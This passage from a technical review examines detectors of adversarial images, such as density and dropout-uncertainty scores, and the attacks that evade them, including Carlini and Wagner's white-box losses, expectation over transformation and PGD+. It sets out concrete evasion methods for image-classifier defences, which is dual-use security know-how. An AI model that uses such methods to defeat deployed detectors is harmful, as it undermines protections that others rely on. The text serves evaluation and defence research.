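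The results on these networks also cast doubt on the abstract's claim that the method generalises well across architectures. Even after training on the Carlini and Wagner attack, Lee and colleagues' version of the combined detector detected it on CIFAR-10 with an ROC-AUC of only 58.7% on DenseNet and 55.9% on ResNet. The substitute for dropout and the version of the attack may each explain part of the gap with Feinman and colleagues' 92.2%.

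The released code fits the regression to scores from the test images and then computes the ROC-AUC on those same images, although the paper describes training on adversarial versions of the training images. This probably inflates the result very little, because the regression has only three weights and is fitted to thousands of images. The code also handles only one attack at a time and does not implement the Carlini and Wagner attack, so it cannot reproduce the overall figures. Later comparisons, including the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), which re-tested eight detectors, continued to train and test on the same attack.

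### False alarms and informed attackers

The evaluation code removes every test image that the classifier originally mislabelled, along with its noisy and adversarial versions. This excludes about 17% of the clean CIFAR-10 images. Many of them would probably have high uncertainty or low density, which the detector treats as signs of an adversarial input. A detector in use would have to score these images too, so its false positive rate would probably be higher than in the test.

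Feinman and colleagues drew ROC curves but gave no detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. If the detector's scores for adversarial inputs and for other inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an ROC-AUC of 92.6% means that it catches roughly 39% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The same conversion gives 31% for SVHN (ROC-AUC 90.2%), 20% for CIFAR-10 (85.5%) and only 7% for FGSM on CIFAR-10. The real scores may not follow bell curves, so the actual rates could be higher or lower, but an ROC-AUC of 85% to 93% does not imply that the detector catches most attacks at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

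*MEAD* (2022) reported much worse results with other attacks. It tested the combined detector on MNIST against PGD attacks that limited the sum of all pixel changes and used four different losses. The detector's ROC-AUC averaged 59% to 61% against each loss separately and 45.6% when all four were evaluated together. In the joint evaluation, the detector had a false positive rate of 95.7% when set to catch 95% of the attacks.

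None of the attackers in Feinman and colleagues' experiments knew about the detector, so they had no reason to keep the density high or the uncertainty low.

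## White-box attacks on the density and dropout scores

Carlini and Wagner attacked the density and dropout scores separately, with full knowledge of each, and evaded both. They used the $L_2$ version of their own attack and gave every image a target class. Their MNIST network labelled 99.4% of clean images correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet (a deep network in which shortcuts carry activations past some layers), labelled 91.5% correctly. With no detector to evade, the baseline distortions were 2.05 on MNIST and about 0.17 on CIFAR-10.

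### The density score on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack that ignored the density detector already worked, so Carlini and Wagner did not build a white-box attack. For each test image, they found the closest adversarial input and compared the two densities. The adversarial input had the higher density in 80% of the pairs. The detector flags low densities, so in those pairs any threshold that catches the adversarial input also flags the clean image.

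Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with a lower density for 92.4% of their inputs. Neither paper explains the disagreement. The $L_0$ attack that Feinman and colleagues used made changes about 16 times as large, which can move the features farther from all the training data. Their network was also less accurate than the ResNet, and its features may have been arranged differently. The bandwidths may also have differed, but Carlini and Wagner do not report theirs.

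The size of the change cannot be the whole explanation, although it is the most obvious one. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Tianyu Pang and colleagues also ran the $L_2$ version against an ordinarily trained ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the density score detected it with an ROC-AUC of 95.3%. On two other networks, Lee and colleagues' combination of density and class probability did little better than guessing against the Carlini and Wagner attack. How well density works against an attacker unaware of the detector therefore seems to depend on the network and the settings, so the detector's owner would have to measure it on the network in use.

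An attacker who doesn't know about the detector can also make adversarial inputs harder to detect by requiring the network to misclassify them with higher confidence. When Pang and colleagues required the target class's logit to exceed the others by 10, the ROC-AUC on the same network fell from 95.3% to 75.4%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the same weakness in local intrinsic dimensionality, a score proposed by Ma and colleagues and based on an input's distances to its neighbours. High-confidence inputs evaded it even though the attacker didn't know about it.

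### The white-box attack on density

On MNIST, the density detector did catch the ordinary attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a second loss to it. The attacker minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss for reaching the target class and

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \hat K(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\big).$$

Here $\hat K$ is the density score, and $\epsilon$ is the median of the negative log density over the training set. The new loss is positive while the input has a lower density than the median training image, and zero once it reaches that density. An input with zero loss is very hard to flag, because a threshold high enough to catch it would also flag about half of the training images.

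Suppose the median is 3 and an adversarial input starts with a negative log density of 20. The loss is then 17, and gradient descent raises the density until the loss is zero. Raising the density further would not lower the loss, so the search goes back to reducing the distortion.

They ran the attack in two phases. The first is the ordinary attack, which produces an image that has the target label but that the detector usually flags. The second starts from that image and minimises the full expression. This allows a different constant $c$ in each phase, since the best value for changing the label may not be the best for raising the density. The second phase uses the target class's density because the detector compares an input with training images of its predicted class, and the starting image is already classified as the target.

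The attack on MNIST produced inputs that the density detector missed, with an average distortion of 3.81, 86% more than without a detector. Across the 784 pixels of an image, this is a typical change of about 14% of the range from black to white, compared with 7% without the detector. Carlini and Wagner wrote that people begin to notice changes of this size.

### Why the loss uses a logarithm

The density itself would make a poor loss because an adversarial input far from the training data would have almost no gradient to move it back. For a single stored vector, a bandwidth of 1 and an input whose features lie at distance $d$ from that vector, the kernel value is $e^{-d^2}$ and its slope has size $2d\,e^{-d^2}$. The slope is 0.74 at a distance of 1 but about $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ at a distance of 5, which is about five billion times smaller.

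The negative logarithm of the same kernel value is $d^2$, which has a slope of 2 at distance 1 and 10 at distance 5. Because the slope varies this little, one value of $c$ can work throughout the search. The same consideration applies to the choice between logits and probabilities in the basic attack.

With many stored vectors, the gradient of the negative log density with respect to the features $\phi$ is

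$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\Big(\phi(x') - \sum_i w_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big), \qquad w_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j},$$

where $k_i$ is the kernel value of training image $i$. The sum is a weighted average of the stored vectors in which the nearest ones count most. Each step of the attack therefore pulls the input's features towards the closest part of the target class's training data. Far from the data the pull gets stronger, whereas the gradient of the plain density vanishes there.

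### An attacker with 5% of the training data

Computing the exact density at every step means measuring the distance to about 6,000 stored vectors, one for each training image of the target digit. Carlini and Wagner started with a random sample of 100 training images. The density is an average over training images, so a random sample gives an unbiased estimate, and the attacker needs only a rough direction.

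The logarithm of a noisy estimate is on average lower than the logarithm of the true value, so a small sample tends to make an input look more suspicious than it is. This bias favors the attacker, but gradient descent could still overfit to the sample by moving the features close to a few of the 100 sampled points, in a spot where the full training set is sparse.

A test with a limited-knowledge attacker suggests that overfitting was not a serious problem. The defender built the density estimate from the first 95% of the MNIST training data, and the attacker built one from the remaining 5%, about 300 images per digit. The attack still succeeded, with the same distortion as before.

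The attacker in this test knew the classifier, and so knew how it turns an image into a feature vector. The only secret was which images were stored. Keeping that secret protects very little, because any few hundred handwritten 8s will produce feature vectors in much the same region. The test did not measure the harder task of an attacker who also lacked the classifier.

Carlini and Wagner believe the density score worked better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 because the detector is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the network's features. In earlier work they cite, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which also classifies an input by its similarity to training points, resisted adversarial inputs on MNIST. This makes the detector's success on MNIST less surprising, but it does not explain why adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 had higher densities than clean images.

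### A first attack on the dropout score fails

Against an attacker unaware of the detector, the dropout score caught 95% of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 and 75% on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner gave no false positive rates for these figures. They used 30 passes and found that using more than 20 made little difference.

Their first white-box attack reused a construction that had defeated detectors made from neural networks. It treats the classifier and the detector as one classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". For $N$ ordinary classes with logits $Z(x)_i$, an uncertainty score $U(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$, the extra class has the logit

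$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(1 + U(x) - \tau\big)\cdot \max_i Z(x)_i.$$

When the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the factor in brackets is greater than 1, so the extra logit is higher than all the others if the largest ordinary logit is positive. When the uncertainty is below the threshold, one of the ordinary classes has the highest logit. An input that $G$ assigns to the target class has therefore fooled the real classifier and passed the detector. The ordinary attack can then run on $G$ with no other changes.

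This time the construction worked poorly, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the uncertainty score, which depends on probabilities and so has the scaling problem that the basic attack avoids by using logits. The gradient is tiny for the thinned networks that most need to change and large for those already near the boundary, so no single constant $c$ suits both, and gradient descent rarely finds a successful input. The 60% detection rate was due to this weakness in the loss, which the next attempt removed.

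### Fooling many thinned networks at once

The second attack leaves the uncertainty score out of the loss altogether. The score is low when all the passes agree, so the attacker tries to make them agree on the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner drew $K$ thinned networks, fixed which units were off in each, and added up the ordinary attack loss over all of them:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\big(\max\{Z_j(x')_i : i \neq t\} - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big),$$

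where $Z_j$ gives the logits of the $j$-th thinned network and $t$ is the target class. Each term depends on logits, so a network that firmly favors the original class contributes as strong a gradient as one near its boundary. A network that already prefers the target by the margin $\kappa$ contributes none, which leaves the search to work on the networks that still disagree.

The attacker has to fool nearly all of the possible thinned networks, because the detector draws new ones for every input. If one of 30 passes confidently predicts a different class from the rest, the summed variance is about 0.064, about three times the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner had used on MNIST against simpler attacks.

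Even when all the passes pick the target class, their probabilities can vary enough for the detector to flag the image. If half of the passes give the target class a probability of 50.1% and the rest give it 99%, the summed variance is 0.12. The attack has to push most networks well past the decision boundary, which requires a larger change to the image.

The attack evaded the dropout detector 98% of the time. On MNIST, the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest distortion required by any of the ten detectors they tested, although their own attack on the density score needed 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the distortion was 1.1, which they describe as five times the baseline, but it is more than six times the 0.17 they report elsewhere for an unprotected network.

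Even so, people could not see the change on CIFAR-10. A distortion of 1.1 across the 3,072 numbers in an image means that each number typically changes by 0.02, or about 5 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. This is also within commonly allowed limits, since many tests on CIFAR-10 let the attacker change every number by up to 0.031, which permits a distortion of up to 1.7.

### Transfer between networks

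Carlini and Wagner next trained two MNIST networks on different parts of the training data, attacked one and tested the adversarial inputs on the other. These inputs evaded the second network's dropout detector 90% of the time. Raising the average distortion by 15%, to 4.23, increased the rate to 98%.

The limited-knowledge attack needed only slightly more distortion than the white-box attack, which Carlini and Wagner interpreted as a point in the detector's favor. Attackers who know everything about a network normally have a much easier task than those who must rely on transfer, and the dropout score removed most of that advantage. An input that fools thousands of thinned versions of one network is already close to one that fools a separately trained network. Carlini and Wagner found the same on CIFAR-10, where transferable inputs needed about four times the distortion of ordinary ones,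 and gave this as the reason for the large increase in distortion there.

They concluded that dropout was the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken. They also considered randomisation the most promising direction, because a randomised detector might succeed if someone found a way to stop adversarial inputs from transferring. But they were comparing dropout with nine weaker defences. On CIFAR-10, an invisible change evades the detector 98% of the time, so it does not protect the classifier. It does force the attacker to make a larger change, which could matter if something else also limits what the attacker can do.

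### Expectation over transformation

The idea of optimising over many random versions of a system soon had a more general form. In July 2017, two months after the attack on dropout appeared, Anish Athalye and three colleagues circulated a method called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted adversarial objects that a camera could photograph from any side. An ordinary adversarial image often stops working after a slight rotation or a change of lighting. Their attacker therefore chooses a distribution $T$ of such transformations and maximises the average log-probability of the target class,

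$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big],$$

while keeping the average distance between the transformed adversarial and original images small. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker can draw some transformations at random, compute a gradient for each and move in their average direction.

They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random rotation, scaling, shifts, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier assigned the target class to 96.4% of the transformed versions of an adversarial image. They also printed a plastic turtle with an adversarial pattern on its surface, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

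The attack on dropout applies the same principle as expectation over transformation, but to random networks instead of random changes to the input. Carlini and Wagner fixed their sample of thinned networks in advance, whereas expectation over transformation draws a new sample at every step. An attack can overfit to a fixed sample. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, and its inventors attacked it using a small fixed set of padding patterns. The classifier still labelled 32.8% of the images correctly. With fresh samples, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced that to zero, and their inputs reached the target class every time, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. The 98% success rate against dropout suggests that the fixed sample of thinned networks was large enough to avoid overfitting.

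*Obfuscated Gradients* also covers stochastic activation pruning, a defence similar to dropout. It switches off units at random while the network is in use, with probabilities that depend on the size of their activations. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step, which is based on one random draw and does not reliably work against the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner instead summed ten gradients from separate draws at each step. With changes of up to 0.031 per input value on CIFAR-10, they reduced the network's accuracy to zero. They classify such cases as "stochastic gradients", in which a random defence looks strong only because the attacker follows the gradient of one random version.

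### Attacking several scores together

Feinman and colleagues recommended using both scores together. Their BIM-B results on CIFAR-10 had shown that an input can evade one score without evading the other. Carlini and Wagner attacked each score separately, so their results do not show how much distortion an attack would need to evade both.

In the closest experiment, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined the density score with the neural-network detector of Metzen and colleagues and a similar one by Zhitao Gong and colleagues that takes the image itself as input. The system rejected an input if any of the three detectors flagged it. To attack it, He, Wei and colleagues defined each detector's score to be above zero when the detector classified an input as adversarial, then used the highest of the three scores in the extra-class construction. On CIFAR-10, the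 average distortion rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which is still too small to see.

To find out why three detectors added so little, He and colleagues made inputs that evaded one detector and tried them on the others:

| Inputs made to evade | Evaded Gong | Evaded Metzen | Evaded density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

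They concluded that inputs which fool one detector often fool the others. For density, this holds mostly in one direction. Inputs made to fool the neural-network detectors nearly always passed the density test, as expected if density hardly works on their CIFAR-10 network, but inputs made to evade density usually failed the other two tests. The density score therefore probably contributed little to the combination, and the rise to 0.18 is probably due more to the other two detectors.

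An attacker can target the density and dropout scores together without using a loss for either. In Feinman and colleagues' networks, dropout begins after the last pooling layer. If an attacker altered an image until that layer's output matched its output for a training image of the wrong class, the network would give the same answer for both images whichever units were dropped, so their dropout uncertainty would be the same. With dropout off, their final hidden layers would also match, giving them the same density. The altered image would therefore look as ordinary as the training image on both scores. An exact match could require a visible change, but a rough match is enough, and it is easier to find when the attacker has many training images to choose from.

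An attacker could also add the many-network loss to the density loss and minimise both. Such attacks have become a standard part of testing, and Zhou and colleagues attacked their own pair of batch statistics this way in 2026. The 2021 review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* re-tested density and dropout together, but with standard attacks that have no term for the detector. Even so, on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the combined detector failed to learn to recognise inputs from two versions of PGD and from DeepFool, another standard attack.

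### Reverse cross-entropy training

Pang and colleagues kept the density detector and changed the classifier. They argued that ordinary training spreads each class's features over a wide region, where an attacker can easily find a point that looks normal. If the features of clean inputs occupied a much narrower region, an attacker would have to place an adversarial input's features more precisely to evade the detector.

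Their method, reverse cross-entropy, first trains the network to be wrong in a particular way. For an image of a 3, the desired output is a probability of 0 for the class 3 and 1/9 for each of the other nine digits. With $L$ classes and correct class $y$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\log F(x)_j.$$

After training, they reverse the sign of every logit. Suppose the network gives the correct class a logit of −6 and every other class a logit of 0. The correct class then has a probability of 0.03%, and the others have 11.1% each. Reversing the signs gives the correct class a logit of 6 and a probability of 97.8%, and leaves the others with about 0.2% each. The result is an ordinary classifier except that it assigns all the wrong classes about the same low probability.

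Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct class but doesn't even out the probabilities of the wrong ones, so a network may assign an image of a 3 a much higher probability of being an 8 than of being a 1. Label smoothing, a simpler method, also evens out the wrong classes, but it trains the network to be less confident in the correct one. Pang and colleagues proved that their method avoids this bias. If the reversed network's outputs are within $\alpha$ of the desired ones, then after the change of sign the probabilities are within $\alpha(L-1)^2$ of a fully confident correct answer, and the probabilities of any two wrong classes differ by at most $2\alpha^2(L-1)^2$. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bounds are 0.081 and 0.00016.

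The equal probabilities restrict the attacker. An ordinary adversarial input raises the logit of one wrong class until it overtakes the correct one. As that logit rises, the wrong classes' probabilities become unequal and the features leave the narrow region where clean inputs lie. An attacker who had to keep those probabilities equal could cross the boundary only at the point where all ten classes are equally likely. The classifier's confidence there is only 10%, which is easy to detect.

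Training with reverse cross-entropy did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. A 32-layer ResNet trained this way mislabelled 7.02% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.13% after ordinary training. Against attackers unaware of the detector, it raised the density score's ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 from 84.2% to 93.9% for a targeted version of the basic iterative method, from 85.8% to 95.4% for JSMA, and from 75.4% to 91.8% for the high-confidence Carlini and Wagner attack. For FGSM, the ROC-AUC fell from 99.7% to 98.0%. Reverse cross-entropy also made the densities of noisy images similar to those of clean ones. With ordinary training, noise lowered density enough that the detector confused noisy images with some adversarial ones.

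Pang and colleagues then ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on density, with the same target at the training median:

| Dataset | Training | Inputs that missed the density target | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1% | 1.88 |
| MNIST | Reverse cross-entropy | 77% | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reverse cross-entropy | 12% | 0.85 |

(The distortions are converted from their scale, on which they reported 17.12, 31.59, 1.26 and 3.89.) Nearly every attack succeeded with ordinary training, which confirms Carlini and Wagner's result on a different network. Training with reverse cross-entropy roughly doubled the distortion on MNIST and tripled it on CIFAR-10.

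Pang and colleagues describe their method as an effective defence against white-box attacks, but on CIFAR-10 the attack still reached its target 88% of the time. They also write that people can easily see the changes, but the average distortion of 0.85 is less than the 1.1 that Carlini and Wagner called imperceptible on the same dataset. How visible a change is also depends on where in the image it falls.

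The 77% on MNIST is the share of adversarial inputs whose density remained below that of the median training image, not a detection rate. A detector with its threshold at that median would flag about half of all clean images. One with a threshold low enough to flag only 1% of clean images might miss some of these adversarial inputs.

There are also signs that the attack was not working properly. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists failure under unlimited distortion as a warning sign. The white-box attack on density has no distortion limit, yet it misses its density target 77% of the time. A solution always exists, because the attacker could turn the image into a typical training image of the target class, so in those cases the search failed to find it.

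The same doubt applies to a further test, in which Pang and colleagues required the target's logit to lead by 5, so that the input would pass a check on the classifier's confidence as well as on density. No input reached the density target on either dataset with either kind of training. They took this as evidence that fooling both checks at once is difficult. But ordinary training images of the target class presumably pass both checks, and the attack failed even on the ordinarily trained networks, where the density check alone had barely hindered it. A badly scaled loss could produce the same result, as it did in the first attack on dropout. An obvious next step would be to run the search in two phases, as Carlini and Wagner had.

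Pang and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not know the classifier and crafted inputs on a smaller substitute network. Fewer than 15% of these inputs fooled the target network on CIFAR-10, and fewer than half did on MNIST. The inputs had only just crossed the substitute's class boundary, and such low-confidence inputs are known to transfer poorly.

The attack's long computing time is a weaker kind of protection. The white-box attack took about 700 seconds per image against networks with ordinary training and 1,300 seconds against those trained with reverse cross-entropy, compared with 45 to 55 seconds for the attack without a density term. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that making an attack slower to run does not make a defence more robust.

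The method's inventors made all of these measurements. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* thought the evaluation appeared proper, but such reviews do not involve new attacks. The increase in distortion is probably real, since it appeared on both datasets, but it is uncertain how much of it would remain under a better-tuned attack.

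## Whether better Bayesian inference detects adversarial inputs

Carlini and Wagner evaded dropout uncertainty 98% of the time, but dropout is only a rough approximation to Bayesian inference. Smith and Gal suspected this was why it failed. They expected a network with more accurate uncertainty to be harder to fool, even without training on attacks. Researchers have since tested this idea with other measures of uncertainty and with more accurate inference.

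### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A classifier can be uncertain about an image for two reasons. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty arises when the image is ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not help. Model (epistemic) uncertainty arises when the training data contains nothing similar to the image, so networks that fit the data equally well classify it differently. If adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold, they should have high model uncertainty.

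Entropy can separate the two. The entropy of a prediction $p$ is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose that $T$ networks drawn from the posterior give the predictions $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$, with average $\bar y$. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar y)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\hat y_t)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{model uncertainty}}.$$

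The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the network's weights. It measures how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the correct label.

In Gal's cat-and-dog example, the total uncertainty is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) both when every pass gives (0.5, 0.5) and when half the passes give (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1). The uncertainty is all data uncertainty in the first case and all model uncertainty in the second, so a detector that used only the total could not distinguish them.

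Smith and Gal also showed that the variance score of Feinman and colleagues is the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the earlier example with four dropout passes, the summed variance is 0.17 and the mutual information is 0.20. Switching from variance to mutual information therefore changes the detector only slightly, and an attack that makes the passes agree lowers both.

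The choice between mutual information and total entropy matters more. Smith and Gal took 3,000 pairs of MNIST digits from different classes and made an image halfway between each pair in two ways. Averaging the pixels superimposed the two digits, giving an image off the data manifold. Averaging the codes from an autoencoder gave a plausible but ambiguous digit. Total entropy was high for both kinds of image, so a detector based on it would raise false alarms on ambiguous handwriting. Mutual information was higher for the averaged pixels than for the averaged codes.

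Mutual information also has a weakness, because it can never exceed the total entropy. If the averaged prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 99%, the mutual information is at most 0.056 nats. An attacker who makes the network confident enough in the wrong class will therefore pass a test based on either quantity. Smith and Gal pointed out that ordinary attacks already tend to increase the network's confidence in the wrong class.

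### Conditions that rule out adversarial inputs

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a model has no adversarial inputs if it meets two conditions:

1. The model gives the same output after any transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as a small shift of the image.
2. Its model uncertainty is above a fixed level everywhere except in small balls around the training inputs and their transformed copies.

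Their proof is for two classes. It calls a prediction confident if the probability of class 1 is above $1-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ might be 0.1. It also assumes that no training input has both labels, that every network drawn from the posterior gives each training input's correct label a probability of exactly 1, and that the output changes continuously with the input. The argument then runs as follows:

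1. At a training input, the averaged prediction is completely certain and correct. By continuity, there is a ball around that input in which the prediction remains confident and keeps the same label.
2. Outside all the balls, the second condition makes the mutual information greater than $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. The total entropy is at least as large, so the prediction there is not confident.
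3. Every input is either inside a ball, where it gets the label of the training input at the centre, or outside, where the model's low confidence allows a detector to reject it. In neither case can a small change produce a confident error.

The first condition stops the model from rejecting nearly everything, but does not help exclude adversarial inputs. On the two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, a model that met only the second condition would accept only points very close to its training data and reject the rest of each sphere. If the model's output depends only on a point's distance from the centre, one training point per sphere covers every other point on that sphere. This resolves the apparent conflict with Gilmer and colleagues' result, because their ReLU network did not have this invariance built in.

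The proof relies mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. No continuous model can satisfy a strict reading of this condition, because the total entropy at the edge of a ball is at most $H(\epsilon)$, and the mutual information cannot exceed the total. The definition would need a thin shell around each ball where uncertainty can rise, and the proof would not cover inputs in that shell. Gal and Smith state that theirs is not an existence proof and note that uncertainty must increase quickly in a region where the prediction changes slowly.

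Real networks fall short of both conditions. Nobody can list all the transformations that leave a photograph's label unchanged, so nobody can build them all into a network. Gal and Smith considered this the smaller problem, since image classifiers do well on new test images. They thought the main problem was that uncertainty from practical approximations to Bayesian inference does not increase fast enough away from the training data.

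### An experiment with known density

To test the theory, Gal and Smith made a set of digit images whose density they could calculate. They trained an autoencoder to encode each MNIST image as a point in two dimensions, kept the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4, and placed a small bell curve on each. The sum of these curves is a kernel density estimate, which they treated as the true distribution. They drew 5,000 points from it and decoded them into training images.

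Attacking an ordinary network with small gradient steps lowered the density of the images at each step, even while they still looked like the originals. This supports the claim that these attacks move images off the data manifold, although random noise would probably lower the density too.

For the Bayesian network, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which researchers regard as the most accurate method for sampling a network's weights. HMC treats a set of weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is lowest where the posterior probability is highest. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion and records where it ends up. Over many pushes, HMC samples sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The resulting mutual information was closely related to the true density, and uncertainty was high where images were rare.

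They then used the momentum iterative method, a version of the basic iterative method that carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. As a control, they added noise of the same size:

| Largest change to a pixel | Network | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% |

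Gal and Smith concluded that the attack fails against HMC, since it did little better than noise. But noise changed the HMC network's predictions far more often than the ordinary network's, which makes the comparison look better for HMC. At the larger size, the average entropy was 0.59 for attacked images and 0.53 for noisy ones, so a detector based on entropy would have separated them poorly. The attack was also weak for a random model because it drew only one network for each gradient, whereas Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged over several draws when they attacked random defences.

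On the full MNIST dataset, dropout had gaps where its mutual information was close to zero but HMC's was not. Gal and Smith partly filled these gaps with an ensemble of dropout networks trained from different random starting weights. On photographs of cats and dogs, an ensemble of five detected the momentum attack with an ROC-AUC of 77%, compared with 63% for a single network. The attack was not designed to evade the detector.

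### Errors behind the positive results

The cats-and-dogs test followed the design of Smith and Gal, who had reported the main evidence for mutual information on realistic photographs. They added dropout before the last layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet and used 20 passes. With each pixel changed by at most 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, mutual information detected the basic iterative method with an ROC-AUC of 72.8% and the momentum method with 65.7%. Total entropy scored only 7.1% and 4.8%, so the network was usually more confident about adversarial images than about the clean and noisy images in the test.

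Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code and found three errors:

- **Leaked batch statistics:** The network's normalisation layers were still in training mode, so they rescaled each image using the average and spread of the other images in its batch. The code processed clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, so the detector could respond to differences between the batches.
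- **Faulty noisy images:** The pixel values ran up to 255, but the code clipped the noisy images to between 0 and 1. This erased most of their content and made them all look alike. The network had very low model uncertainty on them, so the detector accepted them and seemed to make few false alarms.
- **Softmax applied twice:** The network already produced probabilities, but the attack software treated them as logits and applied the softmax function again. With two classes, this turns a probability of 99% into 73%. The second softmax flattened the probabilities and weakened the attack.

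After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues found no sign that uncertainty detected the attack. Rejecting the most uncertain images left accuracy on the rest unchanged or lowered it, and mutual information did no better than total entropy. They also tried a stronger attack, which first fooled the network with dropout off and then lowered its uncertainty with dropout on. This attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector. Gal and Smith's later result with five dropout networks may contain some of the same errors, but Feng and colleagues did not check it.

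Similar mistakes explained reports that Bayesian networks resist attacks that change their predicted labels. Ginevra Carbone, Luca Bortolussi and colleagues had reported that an HMC network kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under PGD, but its accuracy in the corrected test was 2.2%. For a network trained by variational inference, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. The original code had applied the softmax twice, and very large logits had caused many gradients to round to zero. The code had also averaged gradients over the sampled networks in a way that weakens the attack.

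### Why to attack the averaged prediction

A Bayesian neural network classifies an input by averaging the probabilities from many sampled networks. An attacker could raise either the loss of that averaged prediction or the average of the sampled networks' individual losses. Feng and colleagues recommend the first approach, which is easy to confuse with the second.

Suppose three sampled networks assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.000001 to the correct class. Their cross-entropy losses are 0.01, 0.01 and 13.8, which average 4.6. A single network with that loss would give the correct class a probability of only 1%, so the attack appears to have succeeded. But the averaged prediction still gives the correct class a probability of 66%, because the attack has fooled only one of the three networks.

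The same problem appears in the gradients. Suppose two networks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. With cross-entropy, the slope of a network's loss with respect to the difference between its logits has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct class. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.99, so an attack on the average loss puts about 91% of the weight on the network it has already fooled. If the attack instead targets the loss of the averaged prediction, the slopes are proportional to $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 and 0.0099, so about 90% of the weight goes to the network that is still right.

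This problem affects attacks that try to raise the loss on the correct class. A targeted attack lowers the loss on the target class instead, so the networks that do not yet predict the target have the largest slopes. Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout used separate losses but avoided the problem because it was targeted.

### Four inference methods under attack

Feng and colleagues then attacked networks trained with four methods of approximate Bayesian inference: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, and two forms of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Parameter-space variational inference gives each weight its own bell curve with a learned centre and width. Function-space variational inference works with the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights, and it had produced some of the best uncertainty estimates on image tasks.

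Their attack, PGD+, has two stages:

1. Take 40 PGD steps that raise the loss of the averaged prediction, until the network mislabels the image.
2. Starting from the result, take another 40 steps that lower the total entropy, staying within the allowed distance of the original image.

Each step of the attack averages over 10 sampled networks. The attack uses the network's prediction for the clean image as the correct label, so the attacker doesn't need the true one. Feng and colleagues found that the two stages worked better than 80 steps aimed at the label alone or at a weighted sum of both goals. They used total entropy for the detector in this test because they had seen no advantage in mutual information. Since mutual information cannot exceed total entropy, an attack that makes the entropy small enough also defeats a detector based on mutual information.

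Feng and colleagues measured detection by average selective accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial. The detector rejects the most uncertain inputs, from 0% to 99% of the set in steps of 1%, and the classifier's accuracy on the remaining inputs is averaged over these steps. If the classifier labels every clean input correctly and every adversarial one wrongly, random rejection gives 50%. They put the worst possible value at 12.5%, when the detector rejects all the clean inputs first, and the best at 87.5%, when it rejects all the adversarial ones first.

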